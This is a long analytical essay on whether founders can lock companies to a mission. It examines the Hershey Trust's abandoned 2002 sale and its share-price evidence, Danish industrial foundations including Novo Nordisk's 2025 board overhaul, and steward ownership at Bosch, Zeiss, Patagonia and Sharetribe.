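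On appeal, Fisher's lawyers conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified but said it had no need to sell within days or weeks. They argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that injures the public. The trustees answered that the public benefits when a trust achieves its particular charitable purpose, not through the jobs its investments support. The trustees' answer fits the deed better. Under Fisher's argument, neighbours would have a claim on almost any large asset a charity owns.

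### The retreat

The trustees had set 14 September as the deadline for bids. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or $89 a share. It promised to keep Hershey's factories open and to call the combined company Wrigley Hershey. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered about $10.5 billion.

The 17 trustees met at a hotel in Valley Forge on 17 September. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours and a personal appeal from William Wrigley, they voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

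The appeals court upheld the injunction the next day, by four votes to one. The trustees had given up before they knew the result, although newspapers had reported that most legal experts expected them to win. The injunction was temporary and gave opponents of the sale more time to campaign, but the trustees' own vote ended the auction. They voted under heavy pressure from the town and from an official who had recently wanted them to diversify.

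In October Morgan dissolved the injunction as moot and ordered the trustees to give the attorney general written notice of any future plan to sell control. He called them "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve", according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. In November ten trustees agreed to leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Their four replacements came from central Pennsylvania. By then Fisher had lost the election, despite claiming in television advertisements that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs.

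### What the share price reveals

Klick and Sitkoff used the episode to estimate what the trust's control cost. They conducted an event study, which compares a share's movement on a day of important news with the movement one would expect from the market that day. They estimated the expected return with the equation

expected Hershey return = λ + φ × market return,

where λ and φ are constants fitted to the 100 trading days before the news, and the S&P 500 index stands for the market. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in Hart and Zingales's model.) Subtracting the expected return from the actual one leaves the abnormal return, the part that the news might explain.

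| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | None yet | $62.50 | | | |
| 25 July | Plan to sell | $78.30 | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
| 4 September | Injunction | $72.51 | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Sale abandoned | $65.00 | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding. The rise on 25 July was more than 21 times the typical daily fluctuation in the abnormal return, so chance is a very poor explanation for it.

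A study of one company can mislead if its shares are unusually volatile or if something else happened on the same day. Klick and Sitkoff therefore repeated the analysis on 600 randomly chosen days. The results for the announcement and the retreat held up, but the result for the injunction weakened. Shares in three other food companies also rose unusually on 25 July, which suggests that some other news helped Hershey too. Allowing for those companies' returns reduced Hershey's abnormal gain only to 22.6 per cent.

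Klick and Sitkoff calculate from the 25.5 per cent figure that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth (range $2.4 billion to $3 billion), including about $850 million of the trust's. They treat this as an agency cost, a loss that arises when people manage somebody else's assets less well than they could. They argue that news of a sale should not have raised the share price so much if the trustees had already been using their votes to make Hershey as valuable as possible.

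Both dollar figures are probably too high. Klick and Sitkoff multiply the percentage gain by Hershey's market value at the end of 25 July, $10.7 billion, which already includes the gain. Multiplying it by the previous day's value, about $8.5 billion, gives a loss of roughly $2.2 billion for all shareholders and $700 million for the trust. The correction does not affect the percentages.

### The town and the school

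The share price reflects what investors expected to receive, but it is much weaker evidence of whether society as a whole would have gained from the sale. A buyer might have paid more because it could run Hershey better, which would create new wealth. It might also have planned to cut wages and jobs, or have overpaid, and then some of the gain to Hershey's shareholders would have come from its workers or from the buyer's shareholders.

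Klick and Sitkoff reply that the source of the premium doesn't matter to the trust, because the trustees gave up money they could have spent on children. That is a good answer on the trust's $850 million, but it doesn't support their further claim that society lost $2.7 billion. They recognise this problem elsewhere in the article, where they decline to use Wrigley's bid to measure the loss because Wrigley's managers might have been willing to overpay in order to run a larger company.

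The study does not estimate how a sale would have affected the town. Klick and Sitkoff divide the trust's $850 million loss by the population, which gives about $67,000 per resident, or $62,000 per Hershey employee, and ask whether the benefit to those people was worth that much. The comparison is useful, but an average doesn't show how much a worker who lost a job would have been harmed. Judging the town's interest would require knowing how many jobs would have been lost, for how long, and whether Wrigley would have kept its promise.

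They also suggest that, if the law had allowed it, the trustees could have sold the shares and given the $850 million gain to the community. But the deed forbade spending trust money on anything but the school, and Morgan's refusal in 1999 shows that permission for another use was far from certain.

Klick and Sitkoff accept that another $850 million would not have affected the school's daily operation. The trust already earned more than the school spent. A sale would have protected pupils against a collapse at Hershey, but the extra money would have helped more children only if the trustees had chosen to admit them.

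Critics had doubted for years that they would. Klick and Sitkoff quote a biographer of Milton Hershey who found that the school served no more children at the start of 2005 than in 1963. They put its enrolment at about 1,700 and the trust's assets at $8.8 billion, or roughly $5 million a pupil. The school planned to reach only 2,000 pupils by 2013. Klick and Sitkoff favour letting courts redirect part of an excessive endowment to similar uses, such as schools in other towns. Former pupils have pressed for changes too, but in 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court confirmed that their association had no standing to sue the trustees.

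### A new law and a familiar town

Fisher's office had announced during the dispute that it was drafting legislation, which the governor signed on 6 November 2002. The law required trustees of charities to consider an asset's economic effect on the community when making investment decisions. A trustee who wanted to sell control of a listed company inherited from the founder had to notify the attorney general and the company's workers in Pennsylvania. If the attorney general objected, the trustee had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale was necessary.

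The charity law scholar Harvey Dale, in *Prudence Perverted* (2006), calls Fisher's position "ill-advised" and objects to the legislature ratifying it. Klick and Sitkoff call the law a radical departure from the usual principle that trustees invest for their beneficiaries alone.

The legislature softened the law in 2004. Under the *Prudent investor rule* in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2021), trustees must still give the attorney general 60 days' notice and consider the community. But the attorney general now has to go to court within 30 days to hold up a sale. There, the attorney general must prove both that the sale is unnecessary for the company's future viability and that it would either breach the trustees' duty to weigh the listed factors or impair the charity's purpose. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not. The 2025 edition of the Pennsylvania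 Consolidated Statutes still lists the section.

Staying independent did not protect the town from layoffs. In early 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, cut 1,500 jobs, about 12 per cent of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico. Klick and Sitkoff point out the irony that Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open. The layoffs show that keeping a company's owner in town is a weak way to keep its jobs there. They do not prove that the sale would have been better for workers, because nobody can know what Wrigley would have done under the same conditions in 2007.

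Merger talks with Cadbury began that January and ended when the trust publicly repeated that it was determined to keep control. The trust's chairman by then was LeRoy Zimmerman, a lawyer who had advised opponents of the 2002 sale. The trust did use its votes that year to replace several company directors, after complaining that Hershey's shares had risen at half the rate of the S&P 500. A financial complaint might be expected from an owner that needs the dividends.

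### Mondelez and the reforms of 2016

In June 2016 the trust rejected a $23 billion offer from Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits. This time the trustees turned down a buyer without a lawsuit forcing them to. They were in trouble with the attorney general for other reasons, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reaches In-Principle Reform Agreement* (2016). One trustee had faced an internal investigation for helping his son get an internship at a firm that managed the trust's money. The trust had dismissed its executive vice president after he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and had dismissed its compliance chief after his letter about the board's feuds leaked.

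The attorney general's office threatened to seek the removal of trustees unless they agreed to changes by the end of July. The resulting deal in principle limited trustees to ten years, capped their pay and gave the office 30 days to object to new appointments. Five long-serving trustees were to leave by the end of 2017. The pay caps did not cover what trustees earned from Hershey or other affiliates.

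A ten-year limit makes a board that chooses its own members less likely to become a closed group, and the right to object gives an outsider some say over who joins. But the trust had already agreed to reforms in 2013, so the office's earlier intervention had evidently not been enough. The office also had problems of its own, since Attorney General Kathleen Kane had lost her law licence. "A broken oversight office can't fix a broken charity," Ric Fouad, a former pupil who campaigns for deeper reform, told Reuters.

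The trust has kept control through all of this. It held 78.8 per cent of the voting power in March 2024, according to a shareholder proposal on PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY*, a page run by a network of responsible investors. The share counts in The Hershey Company's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) imply that the ten-vote class still carried about 79 per cent of the votes in July 2026, with only 27 per cent of the shares. Hershey appointed a new chief executive and separated that job from the chairman's in August 2025. In The Hershey Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026), the new chairman promises stockholders "long-term value", a promise that the head of almost any listed company would make.

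The trust's wealth also remains concentrated in Hershey stock. Blarkad's *HERSHEY TRUST CO* (2026), a copy of a regulatory filing, shows $11.8 billion of listed holdings at the end of March, nearly all in Hershey. Tiarsmith's *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock* (2026) puts the trust's total assets at about $23.6 billion in October. The dates differ, but together the figures suggest that around half the school's fortune depends on one company. The fortune has grown, but this does not show that the trustees of 2002 were wrong to want a sale, because they could have invested the proceeds in other companies that also grew.

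### Who did the binding

Milton Hershey committed his money to a school but did not require his trustees to keep the company, and in 2002 they tried to sell it for the school's benefit. Fisher, Morgan and the protesters stopped them, 57 years after the founder's death, and the legislature then wrote part of that restraint into law. The case is therefore poor evidence that a founder can bind a company to stay independent, and better evidence that an outside enforcer can keep a mission body on a course it wants to leave.

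The founder played some part in this, because he chose a charitable trust, which the attorney general oversees. Trustees cannot dismiss the attorney general or amend the trust to remove the office's power to sue, so this check is stronger than anything in the Ben & Jerry's contract. State attorneys general also oversee the nonprofit behind OpenAI.

Schelling's point that somebody must want to enforce a commitment helps explain why the trustees could not complete the sale. Fisher had a strong interest in enforcement because he was running in an election, but Hershey's workers and neighbours could vote in it and the school's pupils could not. His successors acted over pay and trustees' terms, which shows that the office could also police conduct closer to the charity's own purpose. In 2002, though, it defended jobs and the company's independence, probably at the expense of the fund that the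 deed reserved for children. When a founder relies on an elected official for enforcement, that official has considerable room to decide what the mission is.

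## Danish industrial foundations and Novo Nordisk

Pennsylvania's attorney general has to go to court to stop the Hershey Trust from selling its company. In Denmark, the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, has a similar job, and some decisions need its consent in advance. By 2011 the agency had more than a thousand industrial foundations on its register, enough to compare foundation-owned companies with other companies, which researchers can't do with a single case like Hershey or Ben & Jerry's.

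Some of Denmark's foundation-owned companies are very large. *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025*, a 2025 article on foundation governance, lists the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Mærsk and the toy maker Lego among them. In *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, Thomsen (2013) estimated that foundation-owned companies made up 5 to 10 per cent of the Danish economy and 54 per cent of the value of the Copenhagen Stock Exchange. Without Novo Nordisk and Mærsk, their share of the exchange was about 20 per cent. The German companies Bosch and Zeiss are also foundation-owned.

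### The gift and the charter

An industrial foundation usually begins when a founder gives it a controlling stake in a company. The Danish Act on these foundations (*Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, Retsinformation, March 2025 version) makes the gift irrevocable. Nobody outside the foundation may own its assets, and the people who run it must be independent of the founder. The foundation must also be able to pursue its purposes for many years, which usually means at least ten, according to Philea (2021), a European association of foundations.

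Unlike an ordinary company, a foundation has no residual owners, who would be entitled to whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Its board can save the dividends it collects from its company or spend them on the purposes in the charter. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's model won by making separate offers to a thousand shareholders. That tactic would fail here because the foundation holds the controlling votes and nobody owns the foundation.

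The Act leaves the choice of purposes to the founder, so any duty to keep the company has to come from the charter. Charters typically make owning the company the foundation's most important objective, according to *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018). A founder who wants to protect anything else, such as fair prices for customers, has to write that into the charter too.

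Thomsen and colleagues present this kind of ownership as a commitment device in Schelling's sense. In their example, staff are more likely to be loyal if they trust the company to keep them on even when layoffs would raise profits. An owner who can never cash in has less reason to break that trust.

Other rules stop the founder's family from turning the foundation back into private wealth. Close relatives of the founder cannot form a majority of the board without the agency's consent. A charter can give the family priority for grants or jobs, but only for relatives alive at the founding and one further generation. Founders and managers may receive only normal pay.

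### The supervisor

The foundation's board must serve only the foundation's purpose and interests. The charter sets out how board members are chosen and can let them choose their own successors. The company's managers may not appoint any of them, and the foundation's chair may not be an executive of the company unless the agency makes an exception. The Danish foundation is a guardian that owns the company and elects its directors, whereas the guardians at Ben & Jerry's depended on the owner to elect them.

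The agency can order a board to obey its charter, commission an investigation at the foundation's expense, dismiss unfit members and cut excessive pay. Auditors must report significant breaches to it. If a foundation gives away far too much or too little for its means, the agency can urge the board to reconsider, and it can order a change if the amount puts the charter at risk. These powers over giving address critics' complaint about the Hershey Trust, whose fund grew for decades while its school did not.

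Foundations have to send the agency a list of the people and organizations they give money to, but they can keep it from the public by filing it as a separate document.

Compulsory supervision is fairly recent. The legal scholar Rasmus Feldthusen recounts that founders could once choose whether to seek royal confirmation of a charter, which brought public oversight. In 1978 the justice minister appointed a committee, and its 1982 report led to two Acts, one for foundations in general and one for those in business. The foundation that controls Carlsberg was already more than a century old by then, so the present law cannot explain how it lasted that long, though the law may help it continue. Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) notes that an ordinary foundation needs no official approval to be set up, while the agency reviews the registration of one that runs a business.

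### Changing the purpose

A board needs the agency's consent before any extraordinary transaction that might prevent it from following the charter or endanger the foundation's existence. Selling a company that the charter requires the board to keep would presumably count. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the burden is on the attorney general to sue.

Boards also need approval to amend the charter. In June 2026 Martin Lidegaard, the business minister, introduced a bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), that would rewrite the rule on amendments. The agency could approve a new purpose at the board's request if the old one was impossible or difficult to follow, or had become unsuitable. The same test would apply to changes in the rules on how the foundation uses its profits. Other changes would only have to be necessary or expedient and in the foundation's interest.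 Boards would need the agency's approval even if the founder had given them power to amend the charter on their own.

This rule comes close to writing Schelling's distinction between new facts and mere temptation into law, with an outsider to judge which of the two motivated the board. Its weak point is the word "difficult", because any promise that requires sacrifice is difficult to keep. A lenient official could therefore approve the changes the rule exists to prevent.

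Parliament can also loosen the rules for every foundation at once, as Pennsylvania's legislature did for charities in 2004. *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Lidegaard 2026), the minister's statement to parliament, describes a bill whose main aim is to lighten the burdens on foundations that own businesses. The bill may be harmless, since much of it concerns paperwork, but the security of a Danish founder's wishes still depends on a statute that parliament can change.

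### The study of 394 firms

Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies. They left out financial firms, firms with assets below 1 million kroner (about €130,000), and foundations that put charitable or government-linked work ahead of business. Those foundations are the most likely to sacrifice profit for a social purpose.

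| Yearly average, except the first row | Foundation-owned | Other firms | Adjusted gap with family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the main owner's stake, 2003–2012 (standard deviation, percentage points) | 11.55 | 14.95 | 2.6 lower |
| Firms that closed or were absorbed | 1.5% | 2.8% | Not statistically significant |
| Managers leaving, per firm | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 fewer (weak evidence) |
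| Equity as a share of assets | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 higher |
| Long-termism index, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 higher |

The first two columns compare very different groups, because foundation-owned firms had 817 employees on average and the others had 38. Thomsen and colleagues therefore adjusted for size, profitability, industry and year. They also compared foundation-owned firms separately with large firms and with family firms, defined as those in which a family held at least 5 per cent.

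A firm counted as closed or absorbed if it stopped filing accounts and later became inactive on the official register. The article presents the rates of 1.5 and 2.8 per cent as totals for the whole period, but the underlying variable records each firm once a year, so the figures are best read as annual rates. After the adjustments, the odds of closure in a given year were about 36 per cent lower for foundation-owned firms than for other firms. Among large firms, they were 58 per cent lower.

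Foundation-owned firms had 29 per cent lower odds of failing to survive than family firms, but the margin of error runs from 55 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher. A family that keeps its company may therefore help it survive as well as a foundation does.

The gap in equity is more solid. Equity is the part of a firm's assets financed by its owners rather than by debt. A firm with more equity can survive a bad year without asking lenders for help. Dependence on a single funder is a known cause of mission drift, so higher equity could also help a company keep an expensive promise, although Thomsen and colleagues did not test that.

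The long-termism index combines nine accounting measures, including research spending, investment, wage growth, job cuts and how soon debts fall due. After adjustment, foundation-owned firms scored 0.012 higher than other firms. The difference is statistically significant but very small, about a tenth of the typical spread between companies.

Fewer managers left foundation-owned firms than other firms once Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for the number of managers at each firm. The unadjusted count was higher at foundation-owned firms, which had more managers. The adjusted difference disappeared after a year of losses. Foundation boards seem to respond quickly to bad results, especially compared with families, who may find it hard to dismiss a relative. The pattern was too weak to be sure of among large firms.

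### Surviving past forty

Thomsen and colleagues also drew Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of firms that survive past each age by multiplying the survival rates observed at every age up to that point. Firms still open when the study ends count only up to their last recorded age, so the method doesn't require guessing when they will close.

On these estimates, a foundation-owned firm had a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for other firms. This difference is easy to misread because foundations usually receive companies that are already established. A founder may hand over the shares on retirement or leave them in a will, perhaps 30 years after starting the business, so companies that failed before then could not become foundation-owned.

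Thomsen and colleagues recognise this and look separately at firms that had already reached 30. Of the foundation-owned ones, 30 per cent were gone by the age of 60, compared with 80 per cent of the others. This comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. Only 30 per cent of foundation-owned firms get past 40, yet 70 per cent of those that reach 30 go on to reach 60, so more than half must have closed by 30. Few companies belong to a foundation at that age, so the 30 per cent survival rate at 40 depends heavily on an unusual group of young firms.

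The curves do not adjust for size or profitability, either. And founders may choose a foundation because their company is already stable and cautious, in which case the long-term outlook partly led to the ownership structure rather than resulting from it. Thomsen and colleagues say that separating these explanations would take a different kind of study. They also doubt that forcing the structure on companies would work, since it suits those that can fund most of their growth from their own profits. AI developers that raise billions from investors do not fit that description.

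Industrial foundations helped fund this research. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Corrigendum*, added a funding statement missing from the original article. It lists nine industrial foundations, including those that control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, and says that the grant agreement guaranteed the researchers complete scientific freedom. Nothing suggests that the funders interfered, and the article reports several results unfavorable to them. But the main evidence for this form of ownership comes from a group funded by such foundations, so an independently funded replication would be useful.

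### Foundations that gave up control

A foundation can lose its company through a sale as well as a closure. The closure figures would leave out many sales, because a company that continues under a new owner still files accounts. The measure of ownership stability would reflect a shrinking stake, but it would not show how many foundations had given up control.

According to Thomsen's earlier paper, about 50 new foundations had joined the register each year since the early 1990s, and somewhat fewer had left. A foundation could leave because it had dissolved, because it had sold or closed its business, or because its sales had fallen below 250,000 kroner. The paper does not separate these reasons, so it is unknown how many foundations sold their businesses, but departures were evidently not rare.

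Between 0.2 and 2.5 per cent of foundations failed outright each year from 2008 to 2011, compared with more than 10 per cent of companies. Thomsen attributes part of the gap to size, because the register excludes the smallest foundations. The law also matters, because shareholders can close a company and take their money back, while a foundation needs the regulator's consent to dissolve and its founder gets nothing.

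These figures cover foundations of every size. Half of those on the register had equity of less than 7 million kroner, while the ten largest held about 74 per cent of the total. What happens to the largest few therefore matters far more to the economy than the average does, so one of them is worth examining closely.

### Jobs, wages and donations

None of the headline results in the 2018 study measures social conduct, so a tobacco company could score well on all of them. The nearest thing to evidence on how firms treat people is the part of the long-termism index that covers changes in wages, staff numbers and job cuts. Foundation-owned firms scored slightly higher on this part than other firms, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size, profitability and industry. They cite a 2017 article by two of them, Børsting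 and Thomsen, for the view that foundation-owned firms are stable, long-term employers, but this part of the index gives that view little support.

Employment at 93 large foundation-owned companies grew from about 210,000 in 2004 to 299,000 in 2010, according to Thomsen's 2013 paper. The companies prospered in those years, but job growth doesn't show that they treated workers well. Some of the growth probably came from takeovers, and most of the jobs at the largest foundation-owned companies were outside Denmark.

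Research on social effects was still getting started in 2020. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) announced a grant of about 1 million kroner to Thomsen, another case of a foundation funding research on foundations. The project was to build an international database and examine employment, social responsibility and philanthropy alongside financial performance.

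The clearest public benefit of the foundations is the money they give away. Thomsen put their donations at about 0.5 per cent of Denmark's national income, most of it for research. This is a real achievement, since shareholders would probably have spent much of the money on themselves. But donating profits a company has already earned doesn't show whether the company gave up any profit to behave better.

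Fried and Reiter use Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg's 2026 distinction between nonprofits that own a business to earn income for their good works and those that own one to make it behave in a particular way. Eldar and Ørberg place Novo Nordisk's foundation in the first group. They write that it controls the company "primarily for profit" and that the company maximises cash flow much as its competitors do.

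### Novo Nordisk's four objectives

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company through a holding company, Novo Holdings. Fried and Reiter list its four objectives:

1. to give Novo Nordisk and related firms a "stable basis" for their business and research;
2. to support medical research, including research on hormones and metabolism;
3. to support hospital research on diabetes in Denmark;
4. to support scientific, humanitarian and social purposes.

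The foundation's first objective is to protect the company, and the other three are ways to spend what the company earns. Novo Nordisk may choose to charge less for insulin or to sell its drugs where they are needed most, but none of the four objectives requires it to.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the foundation wants much the same thing as other investors, a profitable company that keeps paying dividends. They argue that keeping control of the board is enough to meet the foundation's first objective, because it deters takeover bids and activist hedge funds. They therefore think a severe conflict between the foundation and other investors cannot arise.

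They are right about everyday decisions, but a takeover bid could sharply divide the foundation and the outside shareholders. Hershey's shares jumped on the news that its trustees planned to sell. If a bidder offered a similar premium for Novo Nordisk, the outside shareholders might well want to accept, while the foundation would have to consider whether a sale was compatible with providing a "stable basis". Its charter gives it a better reason to refuse than the Hershey trustees had, since Milton Hershey's deed did not mention keeping the company.

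The foundation has kept control of Novo Nordisk through enormous growth. The company's listed shares were already worth more than 400 billion kroner in October 2012, when it was Denmark's most valuable company. As at Hershey, a special class of shares carries extra votes, so the foundation can keep its voting majority even with many outside investors. Funding growth from profits also helps, because it reduces the need to bargain over control when raising new money.

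### The board replaced in 2025

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and by 2025 it was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. That autumn the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how much to change the board's membership. The chair, Helge Lund, said the board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025).

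The foundation won without a contested vote. On 21 October the company called a special meeting of shareholders, and Lund acknowledged that the foundation's voting majority had been a factor. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that he would leave along with the vice chair and five independent directors. The four employee-elected directors would stay, as would Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not class as independent.

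The same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as the new chair of Novo Nordisk. He had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. He had also chaired Novo Holdings since 2018, and Lars Green, another member of the foundation's board, now took over that post. Shareholders elected Sørensen on 14 November, 24 days after the proposal (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

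One of the foundation's candidates, Mikael Dolsten, ultimately did not stand, and the foundation chose not to replace him before the vote. Instead, it left the incoming board to find two more candidates for the annual meeting in March 2026, in addition to one already nominated, according to another notice from Novo Nordisk (2025). The new board therefore began with few members from outside the foundation's circle.

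The mission body clearly kept its power in this case. The foundation was itself the owner, so the directors who disagreed with it had to leave, whereas at Ben & Jerry's the owner changed the rules and the mission's guardians lost their seats.

It is much harder to say that the foundation used this power to protect a social mission. Both sides said the dispute was about skills, continuity and the company's future governance, and neither accused the other of neglecting patients or medical research. A large private investor unhappy with the company's results might have done the same, and the 2018 study found that foundations tend to act quickly when results are bad.

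In the foundation's defence, commercial success is part of its mission. A weaker Novo Nordisk would be a less stable basis for research and would leave less money to give away, so replacing the board to improve results could serve all four objectives. Because the foundation did not have to choose between its purpose and the company's profits, this case is a poor example of drift and a poor test of commitment.

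The change also brought the foundation closer to the company than it normally wants to be. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* reports that Sørensen planned to stay two or three years and told investors that this was "not at all" how the foundation wanted to govern the company in future. Danish law allows one person to chair both boards, but it normally bars a foundation's chair from being an executive at the company.

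Sørensen had reason to be uneasy about chairing both the foundation and the company, because the foundation would partly be judging its own work. In a 2021 article, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen reported that Danish companies tended to perform better financially when their foundation kept some distance from them. A separate company board can tell the foundation that it is wrong, and a more distant foundation may judge managers more objectively.

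Outside shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike the result, but they cannot outvote the foundation. The Business Authority can step in if the foundation breaks its charter, but a mistaken business strategy would not normally breach it. The foundation's board is therefore very free to decide what "stable" requires. A foundation whose charter required it to keep medicines affordable could use the same votes to enforce that aim, even if that reduced profits, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter has no such requirement.

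## Steward ownership at Bosch, Zeiss and Patagonia

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls its company and spends what the company pays it. At Bosch, the German engineering group, two bodies divide these roles. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, holds about 94 per cent of the equity but has no control. The Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, an industrial trust, holds about 93 per cent of the votes and has almost no claim on the profits.

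Steward ownership separates voting rights from rights to profit so that the people who decide whether to close a plant or sell a division gain nothing personally from the extra profit. Members of the trust at Bosch could not keep the money from a sale, however much a bidder offered.

The Purpose Foundation, based in Basel, is the main promoter of steward ownership. Its guide for lawyers, *Steward-ownership* (2021), sets out two principles. Control stays with people who work in the company or have close ties to its mission, and they can neither sell it nor leave it to their heirs. Profits serve the company's purpose, so the company may reinvest them, repay investors, share them with staff and others, or give them to charity. A footnote allows the sale of the whole company in special cases, such as looming bankruptcy, if no one keeps the proceeds for themselves.

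These principles are broad enough for the guide to count Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg as steward-owned. The Dutch lawyer Koele draws finer distinctions in *Stewardship Ownership Foundation*, where she groups Bosch and Patagonia as "double foundation" models and describes what they achieve as an asset lock. An asset lock can keep a company's wealth out of private hands for a century without ensuring that the company treats people well.

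| Company | Who holds the votes | Who receives profits that leave the company |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | An industrial trust (about 93%) | Mainly a charitable foundation |
| Zeiss | The Carl Zeiss Foundation | The same foundation |
| Patagonia | The Patagonia Purpose Trust (all) | The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit |
| Sharetribe | Founders and staff, plus one veto share | Investors, founders and early staff, up to a cap |

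Zeiss fits the principle only loosely, since one foundation has both the votes and the money. It does keep both away from private owners.

### Zeiss under two dictatorships

Ernst Abbe, a physicist and the business partner of Carl Zeiss, created the foundation in 1889 and gave it a statute in 1896. The statute required more of the company than the arrangements at Bosch or Patagonia do. The foundation had to keep its companies economically secure, treat their workers better than private owners would, and support science. The statute also gave staff specific rights, including severance pay, and required managers to make appointments without regard to descent, religion or politics.

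Under the Nazis, Zeiss supplied the German military and used forced labour, which no reading of Abbe's purpose permits. Abbe had relied on the regional government to administer the foundation, but this safeguard became worthless once the state itself demanded these violations. The Hershey Trust relies in a similar way on Pennsylvania's attorney general, who would offer no more protection under such a government.

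In 1945 American troops took leading Zeiss scientists and managers west before Soviet forces occupied Jena, the company's home. The eastern authorities expropriated the Jena works in 1948, while those who had left rebuilt the business in Oberkochen, in south-west Germany. The foundation established a new seat in nearby Heidenheim. The companies in Jena and Oberkochen both claimed the Zeiss name and fought over it in court until they settled in 1971. They came back together after German reunification.

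Abbe had tied his foundation closely to Jena, so the move west departed from his plan. By Schelling's test the move was adaptation, since nobody moved the foundation because its duties had become tiresome. It is harder to credit the ownership structure with the survival of the business, because the same foundation also owned the works in Jena and lost everything there.

Until 2004, the foundation ran Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott directly. A reform of its statute that year turned each into a stock corporation with its own board, while the foundation kept all the shares and remained barred from selling them. The reform let managers run the businesses like modern companies without opening the foundation's assets to private owners. It shows that a founder's text more than a century old can change a great deal while its central restriction stays in place.

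### Job cuts at Bosch

Robert Bosch, who died in 1942, wanted his company to stay independent, keep developing, and give part of its earnings to good causes. His executors and heirs arranged the present division of votes and money in the 1960s.

In September 2025 Bosch announced about 13,000 further job cuts, mostly at its car parts business in Germany, where demand was weak and competition from China was growing. Bosch's owner has no shareholders to please, yet it decided much as a listed rival might have. Staff who had expected the ownership structure to protect their jobs had reason to feel let down. But the founder's purpose did not forbid the cuts, because it is meant to protect the company, and managers can nearly always argue that a smaller workforce makes the company safer.

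The Bosch case therefore clearly answers only one of the three questions about whether a mission lasted. The mission body has kept its power for some sixty years. It is hard to judge whether that body acts on the mission when doing so hurts the company, because the mission is mostly the company's own future. The charitable work is the best candidate for such a sacrifice, but the trust decides how much profit to pay out, and Bosch keeps most of it in the business.

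### Patagonia's two new owners

Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, adopted a similar structure in September 2022, announcing that "Earth is now our only shareholder." According to Lu's *Set It in Stone*, the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, moved all the voting stock, 2 per cent of the shares, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 per cent went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that receives the company's profits and spends them on fighting climate change.

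Lu regards this as a definite improvement on earlier legal forms for companies with a social purpose, whose shareholders can usually vote to amend the charter. He argues that a trust can give people other than shareholders real power over decisions. At Patagonia, however, members of the family and their close advisers oversee the trust, so the founder's circle has kept control even though it made a large sacrifice by giving up the money. Customers, factory workers and people threatened by climate change have no more votes than before.

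By early 2024 Holdfast and its sister organisations had given about $71 million to conservation and political causes, as intended. In June that year Patagonia told about 90 customer service workers in the United States to move closer to one of its regional hubs or leave, and in September it laid off 41 people, roughly 1 per cent of its workforce.

Lu describes the trust's task as keeping Patagonia to its socially responsible methods and its charitable giving. A critic could call the relocation order irresponsible, but "socially responsible" is too vague to rule out a layoff. The commitment to charitable giving is even a reason to cut staff, because saving on wages leaves more money for the climate. Taking private owners out of a company doesn't remove the conflict between its staff and whoever receives its profits, even when the recipient is more sympathetic, as at Patagonia.

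None of this has tested the structure much, because Chouinard's own generation and its chosen advisers still run it. The harder test will come when trustees who never knew him take over.

### The golden share

Few small companies can afford to set up a foundation. The Purpose Foundation offers them a golden share instead, and the Purpose Foundation's *Sharetribe Oy Case Study* explains how one works. Sharetribe is a Finnish company that sells software for building online marketplaces. Its founders, Juho Makkonen and Antti Virolainen, had watched Airbnb and Etsy grow and did not want investors to push them into squeezing their own customers. In 2018 they divided the company's shares into four classes:

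- A-shares carry votes but no dividends. Only people active in the business may hold them, and anyone who leaves must give them up.
- The single B-share, the golden share, belongs to the Purpose Foundation.
- C-shares go to investors and carry no votes.
- D-shares compensate founders and early staff for years of low pay, also without votes.

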